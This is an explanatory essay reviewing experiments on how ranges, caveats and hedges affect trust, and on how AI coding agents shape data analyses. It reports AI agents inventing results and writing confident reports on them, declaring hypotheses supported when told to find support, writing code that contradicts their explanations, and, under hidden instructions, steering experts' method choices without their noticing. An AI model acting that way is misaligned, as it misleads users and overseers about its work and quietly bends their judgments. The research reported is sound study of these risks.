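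The third experiment compared eight versions of a news story about a fall of 116,000 in unemployment. Adding "(range between 17,000 and 215,000)" after the number lowered trust in it by 0.10 points, which was not significant. Giving the same range without the 116,000 lowered trust by about half a point, as did writing "116,000 (±99,000)". Calling the number "an estimated 116,000" didn't affect trust, but it also didn't make people think the number was less certain.

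The fourth experiment used a more political topic, migration from the European Union, and a sample of 1,050 people that matched the British population in age, gender and region. The caveat lowered trust in the figure by 0.62 points, and the ranges had no significant effect. People who disliked immigration trusted the figure less to begin with, but a range or caveat affected their trust about as much as everyone else's. This is encouraging for assistants that answer questions about disputed statistics.

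Van der Bles and colleagues also pooled the four experiments. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Outcome | Range with a central figure | Caveat in words |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The final experiment ran on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Visitors read that unemployment had unexpectedly risen to 3.9%, to "an estimated 3.9%", or to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 who answered a short survey, the range made the figure seem slightly more uncertain but had no measurable effect on trust in the number, the statisticians or the journalist. These readers had chosen to take part and already trusted the statisticians, whom they rated 5.28 out of 7 on average, so people who distrust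 official figures might react differently.

Van der Bles and colleagues point out that someone who had never thought of the unemployment figure as uncertain has good reason to trust it less after seeing the range. The caveat is harder to defend, because it lowered trust more without telling readers how large the error could be.

### Ranges and caveats in a pandemic

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023) repeated the comparison in the spring of 2020, when the stakes were higher. They told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of those aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" reduced trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a caveat that the number could be somewhat higher or lower reduced it by 0.26 points. The caveat also reduced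 trust in the people who produced the number, by 0.12 points, but the range had no significant effect on trust in them.

These losses are small, whereas a nearly identical caveat lowered trust in the number by a full point in the first experiment by van der Bles and colleagues. The effects on trust in the number were similar across countries, although the range lowered trust more in South Korea than elsewhere.

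In a follow-up, 2,309 people in the UK read a figure for average daily COVID-19 deaths. Half saw an estimate for the past week and half saw a forecast for the coming week. The caveat lowered trust in the number from 4.12 to 3.76. The range had no significant effect, and neither wording changed trust in the source. People considered the forecast more uncertain than the estimate when they saw the number alone or with a range, but they did not trust the forecast less.

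No wording in either set of studies significantly raised trust. An assistant shouldn't be expected to gain credibility by disclosing its method, so the argument for disclosure has to be that the information is useful.

Caveats about the evidence behind a number seem to do more harm. *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments with 6,489 people in the UK. In the first, participants read that of every 100 people who tested positive for COVID-19, an estimated 8 would die. Some also read that the quality of the evidence was uncertain because experts disagreed. Across all three experiments, people who read that the evidence was of low or uncertain quality trusted the figure less and relied on it less in their decisions. Giving a reason for the rating made no difference. People who read that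 the evidence was good reacted much like those who read nothing about its quality.

The death rate in this experiment is itself method-dependent, because it changes with the number of people who get tested. Suppose 8 of 100 people with positive tests die, but 300 others have mild infections that nobody tests for. The rate is 8% of positive tests but only 2% of infections:

8 ÷ 100 = 8%

8 ÷ (100 + 300) = 2%

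Schneider and colleagues explained the role of testing to participants only after the experiment. The phrase "experts disagree" gave them a reason for doubt without explaining what the disagreement was about. Trust might have fallen less if a sentence had given the rate for positive tests and explained why the rate for all infections would be lower, but the experiments didn't test this.

### What readers understand and remember

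Readers may lose little trust when they see a range partly because they barely notice it. In the follow-up by Kerr and colleagues, the forecast was 591 deaths a day, with a range from 371 to 1,081. The upper limit is nearly twice the central figure. Yet people who saw the range rated the number's uncertainty at 3.94 out of 7, and people who saw only the central figure rated it at 3.99.

The BBC article reported that unemployment had risen from 3.8% to 3.9%, but the range for the new figure was 3.7% to 4.1%. A reader who understood the range would have seen that unemployment might not have risen. We don't know how many readers drew that conclusion, because the researchers asked them how certain and trustworthy the figure was, not whether they still believed the headline. An assistant can help by stating the uncertainty directly: "The rate was 3.9%, too close to the earlier 3.8% to be sure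 that it rose."

Readers also forget figures quickly. In the second experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, participants read a short text containing a single figure, the number of unemployed people, and had to recall it shortly afterwards. About 54% gave the right number, 30% gave a sensible estimate, and about one in six did neither. Recalling two figures and which method produced each is probably harder, but these experiments didn't test that.

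When people see only a range, many seem to assume that the middle is the most likely value. Smithson (2015), in *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*, reanalyzed a survey in which people from 24 countries read sentences from a climate report that used words such as "likely", then gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the authors meant. In 75% of cases, the best estimate was within five percentage points of the midpoint between the other two.

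The midpoint of a range can be a poor guess. The range for hospital care was 10% to 34%, with a midpoint of 22%, but the researchers' best estimate was 17%. For the forecast of deaths, the midpoint was 726 a day, but the central figure was 591. An assistant should therefore give the central figure along with the range. In the unemployment experiment, this also reduced trust less than giving the range alone. An assistant shouldn't join figures from different methods, such as the Iraq death tolls, into a range, because readers may settle on a midpoint that no method supports.

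Words for probabilities are even less precise. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%. Smithson reports that in the original analysis of the survey, Budescu and colleagues found that people took such terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Putting the numbers next to the word reduced the misunderstanding but didn't remove it.

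### Figures that conflict

All of these experiments concern uncertainty about one quantity. Nobody seems to have tested how readers react to two correct figures, each labelled with its method, such as the size of China's economy at market exchange rates and at purchasing power parity. Larrick and Soll came close when they showed people fuel economy in two units, but both units measure the same thing.

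The closest available research is on conflicting estimates. Smithson distinguishes ambiguity, which can come from one vague message, from conflict, which comes from messages that disagree. If two experts both put the chance of a bushfire between 20% and 50%, their estimates are ambiguous but agree. If one says 20% and the other says 50%, their estimates are precise but conflict, even though they cover the same range. In several experiments that Smithson reviews, people generally preferred vague, agreeing sources to precise, conflicting ones.

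Part of the reason may be that conflict makes the sources look bad. *Neural Correlates of Decision-Making Under Ambiguity and Conflict*, a brain-imaging study, cites earlier work by Smithson in which people tended to distrust conflicting sources but trust vague sources that agreed. According to *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes*, people also make more pessimistic best estimates when sources conflict than when they are vague. They may feel that they have to choose one of the estimates and that the most cautious one is the safest.

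Two assistants that use different default methods without saying so can create this kind of conflict, and a user could reasonably conclude that at least one of them is wrong. If one assistant gave both figures and named the methods, the figures would no longer contradict each other. That should avoid much of the distrust, but this is an inference, because the sources in these experiments disagreed about a single fact.

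A little evidence suggests that an explanation helps. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an experiment by Corbett and Durfee with news stories about climate science. The science seemed more uncertain to readers when the stories included disagreement among experts, and less uncertain when they gave context for the findings. A method label is a short piece of context, though one such as "at purchasing power parity" may not give much context to someone who has never heard the term.

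Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, sorted 48 experiments by type of uncertainty, including disagreement among scientists ("consensus uncertainty") and error ranges and probabilities ("technical uncertainty"). They found that most of the harmful effects, such as lower credibility, came from experiments on disagreement, which never had a positive effect. Error ranges had positive effects or none.

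A newer analysis makes the contrast look weaker. In *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) combined results from 43 articles and found that disagreement and technical uncertainty both made people's attitudes slightly more negative, by 0.12 and 0.15 standard deviations, and that neither affected credibility. Pooling can reveal effects too small for single experiments to detect, which may explain some of the difference. In their own experiment, Gustafson and Rice (2019) found that describing findings as uncertain usually had no significant effect, though disagreement occasionally had a small negative one. Overall, the research gives some reason to avoid saying only that experts disagree, but little reason to expect that giving a second figure will greatly reduce trust.

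A larger effect appears when people have to act on conflicting answers. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answered questions with help from two AI systems. When both systems gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time. When the systems disagreed and one was correct, teams switched to the correct answer only 45% of the time. When one system agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time.

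People may use labelled alternatives in a similar way. Someone convinced that the job market is terrible could read that US unemployment is 4.1% by one measure and 7.9% by another, and remember only the 7.9%. Labels make that harder to do honestly, because the 7.9% is labelled as including part-time workers. When the quiz systems disagreed, one was wrong, and teams had no label to explain the difference.

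### How far people believe a chatbot

The experiments on newspaper-style texts used named or implied human sources, but chatbot users mostly have to judge an answer by how it sounds. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well they do this by showing 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now outdated, and asking how likely each answer was to be right.

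The models' probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than people did. Given one right and one wrong answer, a model assigned a higher probability to the right one 75% to 78% of the time. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right answer higher only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also overestimated how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions. The explanations left out information about reliability that the researchers could extract from the models.

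In a second set of experiments, the researchers had the models begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People adjusted their ratings as intended. Longer explanations also made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A long note on method, such as a paragraph on how economists calculate purchasing power, could therefore make a figure seem more reliable just because of its length, much as extra digits make a speaker seem more confident.

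Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's probability for each answer. They kept only the ratings from cases where the two happened to match, and in those cases people judged the answers more accurately. No participant used an assistant whose wording always matched its confidence, so the size of the benefit in practice is uncertain.

How people interpret a hedge also depends on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested 45 people bilingual in English and French, 45 in English and German, and 45 in English and Japanese. Participants saw a hard geography question and the start of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on emphatic answers, such as "It's definitely...", 66% of the time in English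 and 79% in Japanese.

The researchers multiplied these rates by how often GPT-4o was wrong when it sounded certain on a separate set of exam questions:

English: 66.3% × 11.3% ≈ 7.5%

Japanese: 78.9% × 14.9% ≈ 11.7%

The result estimates how often someone would rely on a wrong answer when the model sounds certain. The estimate is rough because the two rates come from different questions. GPT-4o hedged more often in Japanese, using weak wording in 59% of its replies, but the same people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Hedges are so common in Japanese that readers may treat them as politeness.

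A method label should translate more reliably than a hedge, because "at market exchange rates" means the same thing in both languages, whereas "I think" does not seem to carry the same weight. Rathi and colleagues also note that people tend to rely on plain answers even more than on emphatic ones. Readers are therefore likely to take an unlabelled figure as a confident answer.

### When hedges improve decisions

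Lowering people's confidence helps only if it makes them reject more wrong answers than right ones. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI model has to find it among 24 similar ones. The instruction "Place the pink spiral piece at the top left" may fit two pieces, and the person usually can't see which one the model chose.

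The researchers showed recordings of these exchanges to 210 people in five groups that each saw a different version. Participants decided whether to accept each move or respond another way, such as by undoing it or asking the AI to explain. The AI had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time.

| What participants saw | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
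| Message plus a description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description plus hedges on about half the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description plus hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original message, people accepted wrong moves as often as correct ones. A precise description of the piece reduced their acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points and barely changed their acceptance of correct ones. The description didn't make the AI sound less confident.

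This is probably the closest experimental evidence for stating a default. The description only says what the AI chose, as "at market exchange rates" or "Class A" does, and doesn't estimate the chance of error. People could compare the choice with what they wanted. But participants knew which piece was the right one, while a user who has never heard of share classes can't tell that "Class I" is a mismatch. For that user, the label needs a few more words, such as "the version for pension funds".

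Hedges helped further when the researchers placed them only on wrong moves, but that required knowing the correct answers, and a real assistant has to rely on its own estimate. When the hedges were based on the model's uncertainty, 13 of the 42 hedged moves were correct. People accepted those 13 moves 49% of the time, compared with 87% when the same moves had a description and no hedge. They also accepted wrong moves without a hedge slightly more often, 62% of the time instead of 56%, perhaps because the lack of a hedge reassured them.

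Poelitz and colleagues didn't test the drop from 87% to 49% separately for significance, and the overall differences between this group and the group with only descriptions were not significant. But if the rates held for an assistant that is right 90% of the time, the hedges would do much more harm than good over 100 answers:

90 correct answers × (79% − 60%) ≈ 17 more correct answers rejected

10 wrong answers × (57% − 50%) ≈ 1 more wrong answer rejected

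Kim and colleagues (2024) tested hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." in answers from a language model. Poelitz and colleagues report that the hedges made people less confident in the answers and less likely to accept them, without improving accuracy. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, cite the study as evidence that hedges can reduce overreliance. Both descriptions can be true, because people who become more cautious overall will reject some right answers as well as some wrong ones.

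A good warning may also be useless to someone who has no better way to find the answer. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants saw the model's answer before choosing their own. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. Poelitz and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2020 study in which Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues showed people an AI's confidence scores. People followed the high-confidence recommendations more often, but their decisions didn't improve, because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them.

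General hedges are especially unsuitable for method-dependent questions. They may lead some readers to reject a correct answer, and they don't name the alternative, which would be more useful to readers than a vague doubt.

Where a warning appears also affects how readers respond. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marking uncertainty on individual words or parts of words, on relations within an answer, and on the answer as a whole. Marks on words made people agree with the AI more. When relations were marked, people clicked fewer links, did fewer web searches and reported relying more on the AI, though they didn't agree with it more often. They may have treated the marks as a substitute for checking. An assistant that lists two methods could also discourage checking if readers assume it has covered every method that matters.

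### Caveats over many answers

Most of these experiments lasted less than half an hour, but people use assistants for months. Readers may find a caveat useful the first time but skip it by the hundredth. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research finding that doctors accept fewer recommendations from medical software when it gives them too many to assess.

In their own experiment, participants made a series of personal finance decisions with advice from an AI. For half the participants, the AI withheld advice on a random subset of the decisions. The advice it gave was always appropriate. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes withheld it, while those who felt less knowledgeable tended to accept less. When the AI always gave advice, people who considered themselves knowledgeable also became less willing to accept it over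 time. The researchers attribute this to the effort participants spent repeatedly comparing the AI's advice with their own judgment.

The experiment concerned withholding advice, which is different from skipping a caveat, so it supports only a modest suggestion. An assistant answering a series of questions about one fund could name the share class in the first answer and mention it again only if it changes. Experts would have less to read, and beginners would still get a figure every time.

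People can also learn how much to trust an assistant. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants learned through repeated experience with an AI to correct for confidence signals that were too high or too low. In the researchers' model, people adjust their trust after each trial and learn more from some errors than from others. But when an assistant uses a default method without saying so, users rarely see an error. An investor who keeps getting returns for the wrong plan may therefore never learn to check which plan the figures describe.

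## Who chooses the method when an AI agent analyses data

An AI agent that analyzes a data set decides how to clean the data, how to measure the outcome, what to adjust for and when to call a hypothesis supported. The user usually gets a single result, with no alternatives to choose between, unlike an investor who sees two labelled returns for a fund. Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones (2026), in *AI is writing more research code Who is reviewing it?*, a World Bank blog post, cite a survey in which 39% of economists used coding agents more than once a week. The respondents chose to take part, so the share among all economists is probably lower. In earlier tests, agents scored 77% to 81% on an assessment for hiring research assistants, but the reasons for their analytical decisions were unclear.

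### How much the instructions matter

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 complete analyses with AI agents to measure how much such decisions can change a result. They used three data sets, each with a fixed hypothesis and quantity to estimate. One came from a study in which 29 human teams tested whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. The other two data sets concerned whether AI help slows programmers down and whether people who watch more television news have policy views closer to their declared ideology.

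Specifying the quantity to estimate removes the simplest reason for disagreement, that two analysts are measuring different things. The agents still had to clean the data, choose what to adjust for and pick a statistical model. On the television question, valid analyses gave both positive and negative estimates.

The researchers also varied the instructions. A second AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then read the full record of each run and rejected runs with serious faults, such as made-up results or an estimate of the wrong quantity. In pilot runs, some agents had written confident reports on results they had invented, and others had repeated published findings from memory.

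| Instruction to the agent | Share of runs the auditor rejected |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis described as implausible | 21% |
| Neutral wording | 23% |
| Hypothesis described as plausible | 22% |
| Look for supporting results within conventional practice | 53% |
| Search hard for supporting results | 57% |

In all, 3,303 runs (67%) passed the audit, but the audit did not remove the effect of the instructions. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher with the last instruction than with the first on the television question, and 66 points higher on the programming question.

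An audit can miss this problem because each analysis may be sound on its own. Suppose an agent runs 20 independent tests for an effect that doesn't exist. At the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one test comes out significant is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Repeated analyses of one data set overlap, so the real chance is lower, but a reader who sees only the successful analysis can't tell how many others the agent tried. The auditor could see the others, and it rejected more than half of the runs in which agents looked for support. The auditor was also one of the four models that did the analyses. It rejected 18% of its own runs, the lowest rate of the four, compared with 48% for the model it rejected most often. Its own runs may have been better, it may have judged them more leniently, or both.

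The 66-point gap comes from an instruction that an honest analyst wouldn't give. Describing the hypothesis as plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference. Telling the agent what you expect to find is therefore much less risky than asking it to find that result.

### Estimates and verdicts

In that experiment, each agent decided whether its own results supported the hypothesis, so the instructions could have changed the estimates, the conclusions drawn from them or both. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) examined estimates and conclusions separately in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*. They asked Claude Code and Codex, coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, whether more immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times.

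Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates and Codex 359. Most estimates from the agents and from a sample of 20 human teams had a 95% confidence interval that included zero, so they didn't establish an effect in either direction. On the four main outcomes, the agents' estimates were mostly close to the human teams' estimates. Both agents differed from people when combining several survey questions into one scale, probably because the agents chose the questions more uniformly.

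Telling the agents that the researcher opposed immigration changed which methods they used but not their overall estimates or conclusions. When Claude Code was told to look for results that supported the hypothesis, its estimates stayed essentially the same, but it declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of its reports, up from 10%.

Drawing one conclusion from many estimates requires a rule. For example, an analyst might decide in advance to call the hypothesis supported if at least four of six estimates are negative and statistically significant. Alizadeh and colleagues found that when Claude Code was looking for support, it mainly left the rule out rather than adopting a looser one. Its conclusion could therefore be unjustified even if a reader found every number correct.

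The study covers only one hypothesis, and only one of the two agents changed its verdicts this much. Test results don't fully explain people's conclusions either. Among the 73 human teams, the share of supportive results accounted for only about a third of the variation in conclusions. An agent that reports a verdict should therefore state the rule it used to reach it, just as it should state which unemployment rate it used.

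### Four decisions for a farming cooperative

These agents worked alone. A natural safeguard is to have an expert make the important decisions while the agent writes the code. Anthropic tested how well this works in a randomized trial, which it summarized in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). The full paper is by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*

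Fifty analysts experienced in estimating cause and effect spent about an hour working with Claude Code. Their client was a fictional farming cooperative whose board wanted to know whether to expand or end its advisory service for members. The board would expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), an article from a Chinese AI news outlet, the board did not define productivity, and each decision in the analysis could move the estimate by several percentage points. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the options.

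| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Crop yield per hectare | Yield for each dollar of operating costs |
| Comparison | Change over time on enrolled farms, compared with the change on other farms | Enrolled farms compared directly with others, after adjusting for differences between them |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Larger producers count for more |

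A made-up example shows how much the weighting alone can matter. Suppose the service raises yields by 8% on a farm that grows 100 tons a year and by 2% on one that grows 900 tons:

(8% + 2%) ÷ 2 = 5% with equal weights

(100 × 8% + 900 × 2%) ÷ 1,000 = 2.6% weighted by production

Only the first figure clears the board's threshold. The choice of outcome measure can matter just as much. If the advice raises yields by 5% but raises costs by 4%, yield per dollar rises by only about 1%.

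Most of these decisions depend on what the board cares about. Weighting farms equally suits a board that wants to help the typical member, while weighting them by production suits one that wants a larger total harvest. The choice of comparison depends more on the data. Comparing changes over time works if the enrolled farms would otherwise have followed the same trend as the rest, and a direct comparison works if the analyst can adjust for every important difference between the farms.

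For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip set which option the agent would favor. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), hidden instructions gave the agent this preference and told it to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flip, and none guessed.

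### How often the analysts followed the agent

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option their agent favored 86% of the time. If the agent had had no influence, the coin flip would have matched their choices about half the time. Another way to express the result is that an option was about 72 percentage points more popular when the agent argued for it than when it argued for the alternative:

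86% − 14% = 72 points

Agreement was even higher on the choice of outcome, at 92% according to *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026). This choice can have serious consequences. Zhang and Coston give the example of a widely used American health care algorithm that predicted spending as a stand-in for medical need. It predicted spending about equally reliably for Black and white patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

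KIberblick reports that participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other. That was 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed with them, which implies that about 7% switched when it agreed. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, adds that research experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence.

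The agent also had a randomly assigned preference about the final recommendation, but this had a weaker effect. It raised the share of people who made the favored recommendation by 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). By a standard approximation, the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 35 points, so the true effect could be zero or substantial.

The earlier decisions may have mattered more. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The four flips have 16 possible combinations, with about three participants for each, so a larger trial would have to confirm this. The result makes sense, though, because an analyst whose estimate is 5% will naturally recommend expansion when the threshold is 3% to 4%.

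### What the analysts said about their choices

After the task, the participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

The 15% figure is less damning than it looks, because people who explain why they weighted farms equally normally give their reasons without mentioning who first suggested them. The board can assess good reasons without knowing where they came from. But it needs to know that a different weighting was possible, and it may not learn this from an explanation that contains only the agent's case for one weighting. KIberblick reports that the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

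The missing credit matters more when someone wants a second opinion. Agreement between two analysts is much weaker evidence if both followed the same model than if they worked independently, and readers can't tell from the written explanations that the analysts shared a source.

This would be a minor concern if different copies of an agent favored different methods, as they did in the trial. But when Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without assigned preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. Suppose ten analysts would otherwise divide evenly over how to weight the farms. The chance that all ten choose equal weights is about 1 in 1,000. If each works with an agent that prefers equal weights and follows it 86% of the time, the chance is:

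0.86¹⁰ ≈ 22%

A reader who saw ten matching analyses might take them for a professional consensus. A shared method makes results comparable, as a shared definition of unemployment does, but that doesn't show that the method suits the question.

The 91% figure and the variety that Alizadeh and colleagues found come from different tasks. Their agents could run dozens of analyses and report them together, with up to 107 in a single run, while the agent in the trial had to favor one of two options at each step. Both findings can be true, because a model can explore many methods and still recommend the same one nearly every time.

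### Persuasion or indifference

The trial can't show whether the agent changed people's minds. Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge that participants may simply have gone along with its suggestions. Both options were defensible, so an analyst with no preference lost little by doing so.

Many of them seem to have had no firm view. On 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent stated its preference first on about three-quarters of the decisions. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, people's tendency to keep their judgments close to the first number or suggestion they encounter. The 60% who switched sides are better evidence of real influence, but someone with a slight preference may give it up just to avoid an argument.

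A much larger experiment on politics found a similar result. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, assigned some of 3,160 participants to a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks their attitudes had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points. People usually have opinions about economic policy and may seldom raise it with a chatbot, whereas analysts who have just been introduced to a fictional cooperative have no opinion about how to weight its farms and must choose a weighting to finish the task.

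Whether the analyst was persuaded or indifferent matters less to the board than to psychologists, because the agent's coin flip settled most of the analysis either way. But it does affect the remedy, because a persuaded analyst needs to hear the case for the other option, while an indifferent one first needs a reason to care about the choice.

### Other limits of the trial

Fifty people are enough to establish an effect as large as 72 points, particularly since each made four analytical decisions. Each person made only one final recommendation, which partly explains why the result for recommendations is so uncertain. The trial also tested whether the agent's preference led people to make recommendations that conflicted with their own estimates. The difference was 23 points, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.110).

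Researchers register their analysis plan in advance so that they can't choose a method after seeing which one gives the best result. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered theirs only after the first 17 participants had started. The late registration is unlikely to explain the main finding, because no reasonable choice of analysis would turn 50% agreement into 86%, but it gives more reason for caution about the borderline results.

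The task was artificial in ways that probably increased deference. The data were synthetic, no farm would gain or lose from the recommendation, and the participants knew the statistical methods but not the subject. An agricultural economist would be more likely to have a view about yield per hectare. Almost a third of the participants had at most two years' experience of data analysis, so the headlines about "top experts" are exaggerated.

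The hidden instructions also told the agent to take a side. An agent without these instructions might present both options more often, although, given the 91% figure, it would probably still favor one. The trial used Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have replaced, and nobody has repeated the trial with them.

### Analysts without an agent

Another 11 analysts did the task without an agent. IT之家 reports that 55% of their analyses (about 6 of 11) had serious flaws in the method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent (about 3 of 50). The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it.

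The comparison group is very small, and 新智元 reports that its members chose to work without AI. If so, they may have differed from the others in skill or effort, and the agent may not account for the whole gap. But the gap is large enough to make a ban on agents unattractive, because an analysis with the wrong calculation isn't useful even if a person chose the method independently.

These results also show why ordinary quality checks may miss the agent's influence. A reviewer looking for errors will find fewer in the assisted analyses. The reviewer won't correct equal weighting, because it isn't an error, even when weighting by production would reverse the recommendation.

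### When the code doesn't match the explanation

An analyst who wants to know which method an agent used will probably read its explanation first. Zhang and Coston tested whether the explanation accurately describes the code. They asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write programs that predict risk in child welfare, health care and job training. In all three settings, earlier decisions had affected the outcomes in the data.

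The child welfare task involved workers on a hotline who decide whether to investigate a report about a child. They need to know the risk if they don't investigate, and the researchers used the chance of another report within six months as a measure. Suppose the records contain 100 similar children. Workers investigated 60, and 6 of them were reported again, perhaps because their families received help. They didn't investigate the other 40, and 12 of those were reported again:

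(6 + 12) ÷ 100 = 18% using all the records

12 ÷ 40 = 30% using only the children whom nobody investigated

A program trained on all the records would predict 18%, but a worker deciding whether to leave the next such child without help needs the 30% figure. In Zhang and Coston's notation, the program estimates E[Y | X], the expected outcome Y for someone with characteristics X under past decisions, while the worker needs E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without any intervention. Restricting the data to the 40 children gives the right answer only if they were otherwise comparable to the 60, given what the records contain.

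Unlike the cooperative's options, these two calculations aren't equally defensible for this decision. The next table shows how the five newest models did when the prompt described the data and the setting but gave no advice on method. Each row covers 150 responses.

| Setting | Explanation acknowledged the problem | Code dealt with it | Acknowledged it but didn't deal with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 80% | 23% | 57% |
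| Health care | 42% | 2% | 40% |
| Job training | 81% | 78% | 14% |

The opposite mismatch also occurred. Judging from the figures for job training, about 11% of responses contained suitable code but did not acknowledge the problem.

Acknowledging a problem without fixing it isn't always misleading. Of the 167 responses that did so, 109 warned explicitly that their code did not predict outcomes without the intervention, so a careful analyst could ask for different code. The other 58 were less explicit. The newest models made outright false claims in about 1% of responses, while the six older models made them in 8% of responses when the prompt explained the context.

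The resulting error probably varied a lot in size. In the health care data, only about 0.9% of the records were for patients in the special care program, so including them would barely change the average prediction. It could change predictions more for the sickest patients, who are the most likely to enroll and whom the program is meant to find. Zhang and Coston had an AI model judge the code without running it, so they did not measure how much the predictions changed. The AI judge agreed with one of the researchers about whether the code dealt with the problem in 104 of 105 responses from the newest models.

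A little more information in the prompt nearly eliminated the fault in the newest models. When the researchers explained in plain language how the intervention affects outcomes and when staff would use the predictions, 448 of these models' 450 responses contained suitable code, compared with 51% to 57% of responses from older models. Telling a model to train only on people who had not received the intervention worked for both old and new models, but even the newest ones then named an assumption behind the method in only 21% of responses. A user who specifies the method may therefore get the right code without learning when it is valid.

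People also depart from their stated methods. *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Pörtner) describes a study in which 146 research teams estimated the same causal effect. Giving every team the same research design made their results agree less, partly because some teams didn't follow it correctly. Agreement improved when the study also restricted how they cleaned and prepared the data. A label such as "difference-in-differences" may therefore leave out choices that matter as much as the method it names.

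### Keeping the analyst involved

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that an agent could give the strongest argument for each option, or ask for the analyst's view before giving its own. They also recommend making decision points visible during the work and having analysts state their assumptions. The trial tested none of these remedies, so their effect is unknown.

Asking first should reduce anchoring, but it may not help an analyst who has no view and replies, "Whichever you think is best." Giving that analyst the arguments for each method would help more, but it would make the conversation longer. Analysts would soon lose patience with an agent that did this for every line of code.

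The agent can run an alternative analysis in minutes, which a human assistant often can't. Four decisions with two options each give only 16 combinations, so the agent can run them all. Bertran and colleagues recommend reporting results from many reasonable analyses, along with the prompts that produced them. This makes selective reporting harder, but a table of 16 estimates is a poor answer for a busy board. The agent could put all 16 in an appendix and discuss only the choices that change whether the estimate meets the board's threshold.

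With the made-up figures for the two farms, the agent might tell the analyst: "The service raised yields by 5% if each farm counts equally, but by 2.6% if larger producers count for more. The board's threshold is 3% to 4%, so the recommendation depends on this choice. Does the board care more about the typical farm or the total harvest?" The agent doesn't favor either weighting, and the question is worth asking because the agent can't answer it from the data. If the service had raised yields by 8% on both farms, the weighting would make no difference and a short note would be enough.

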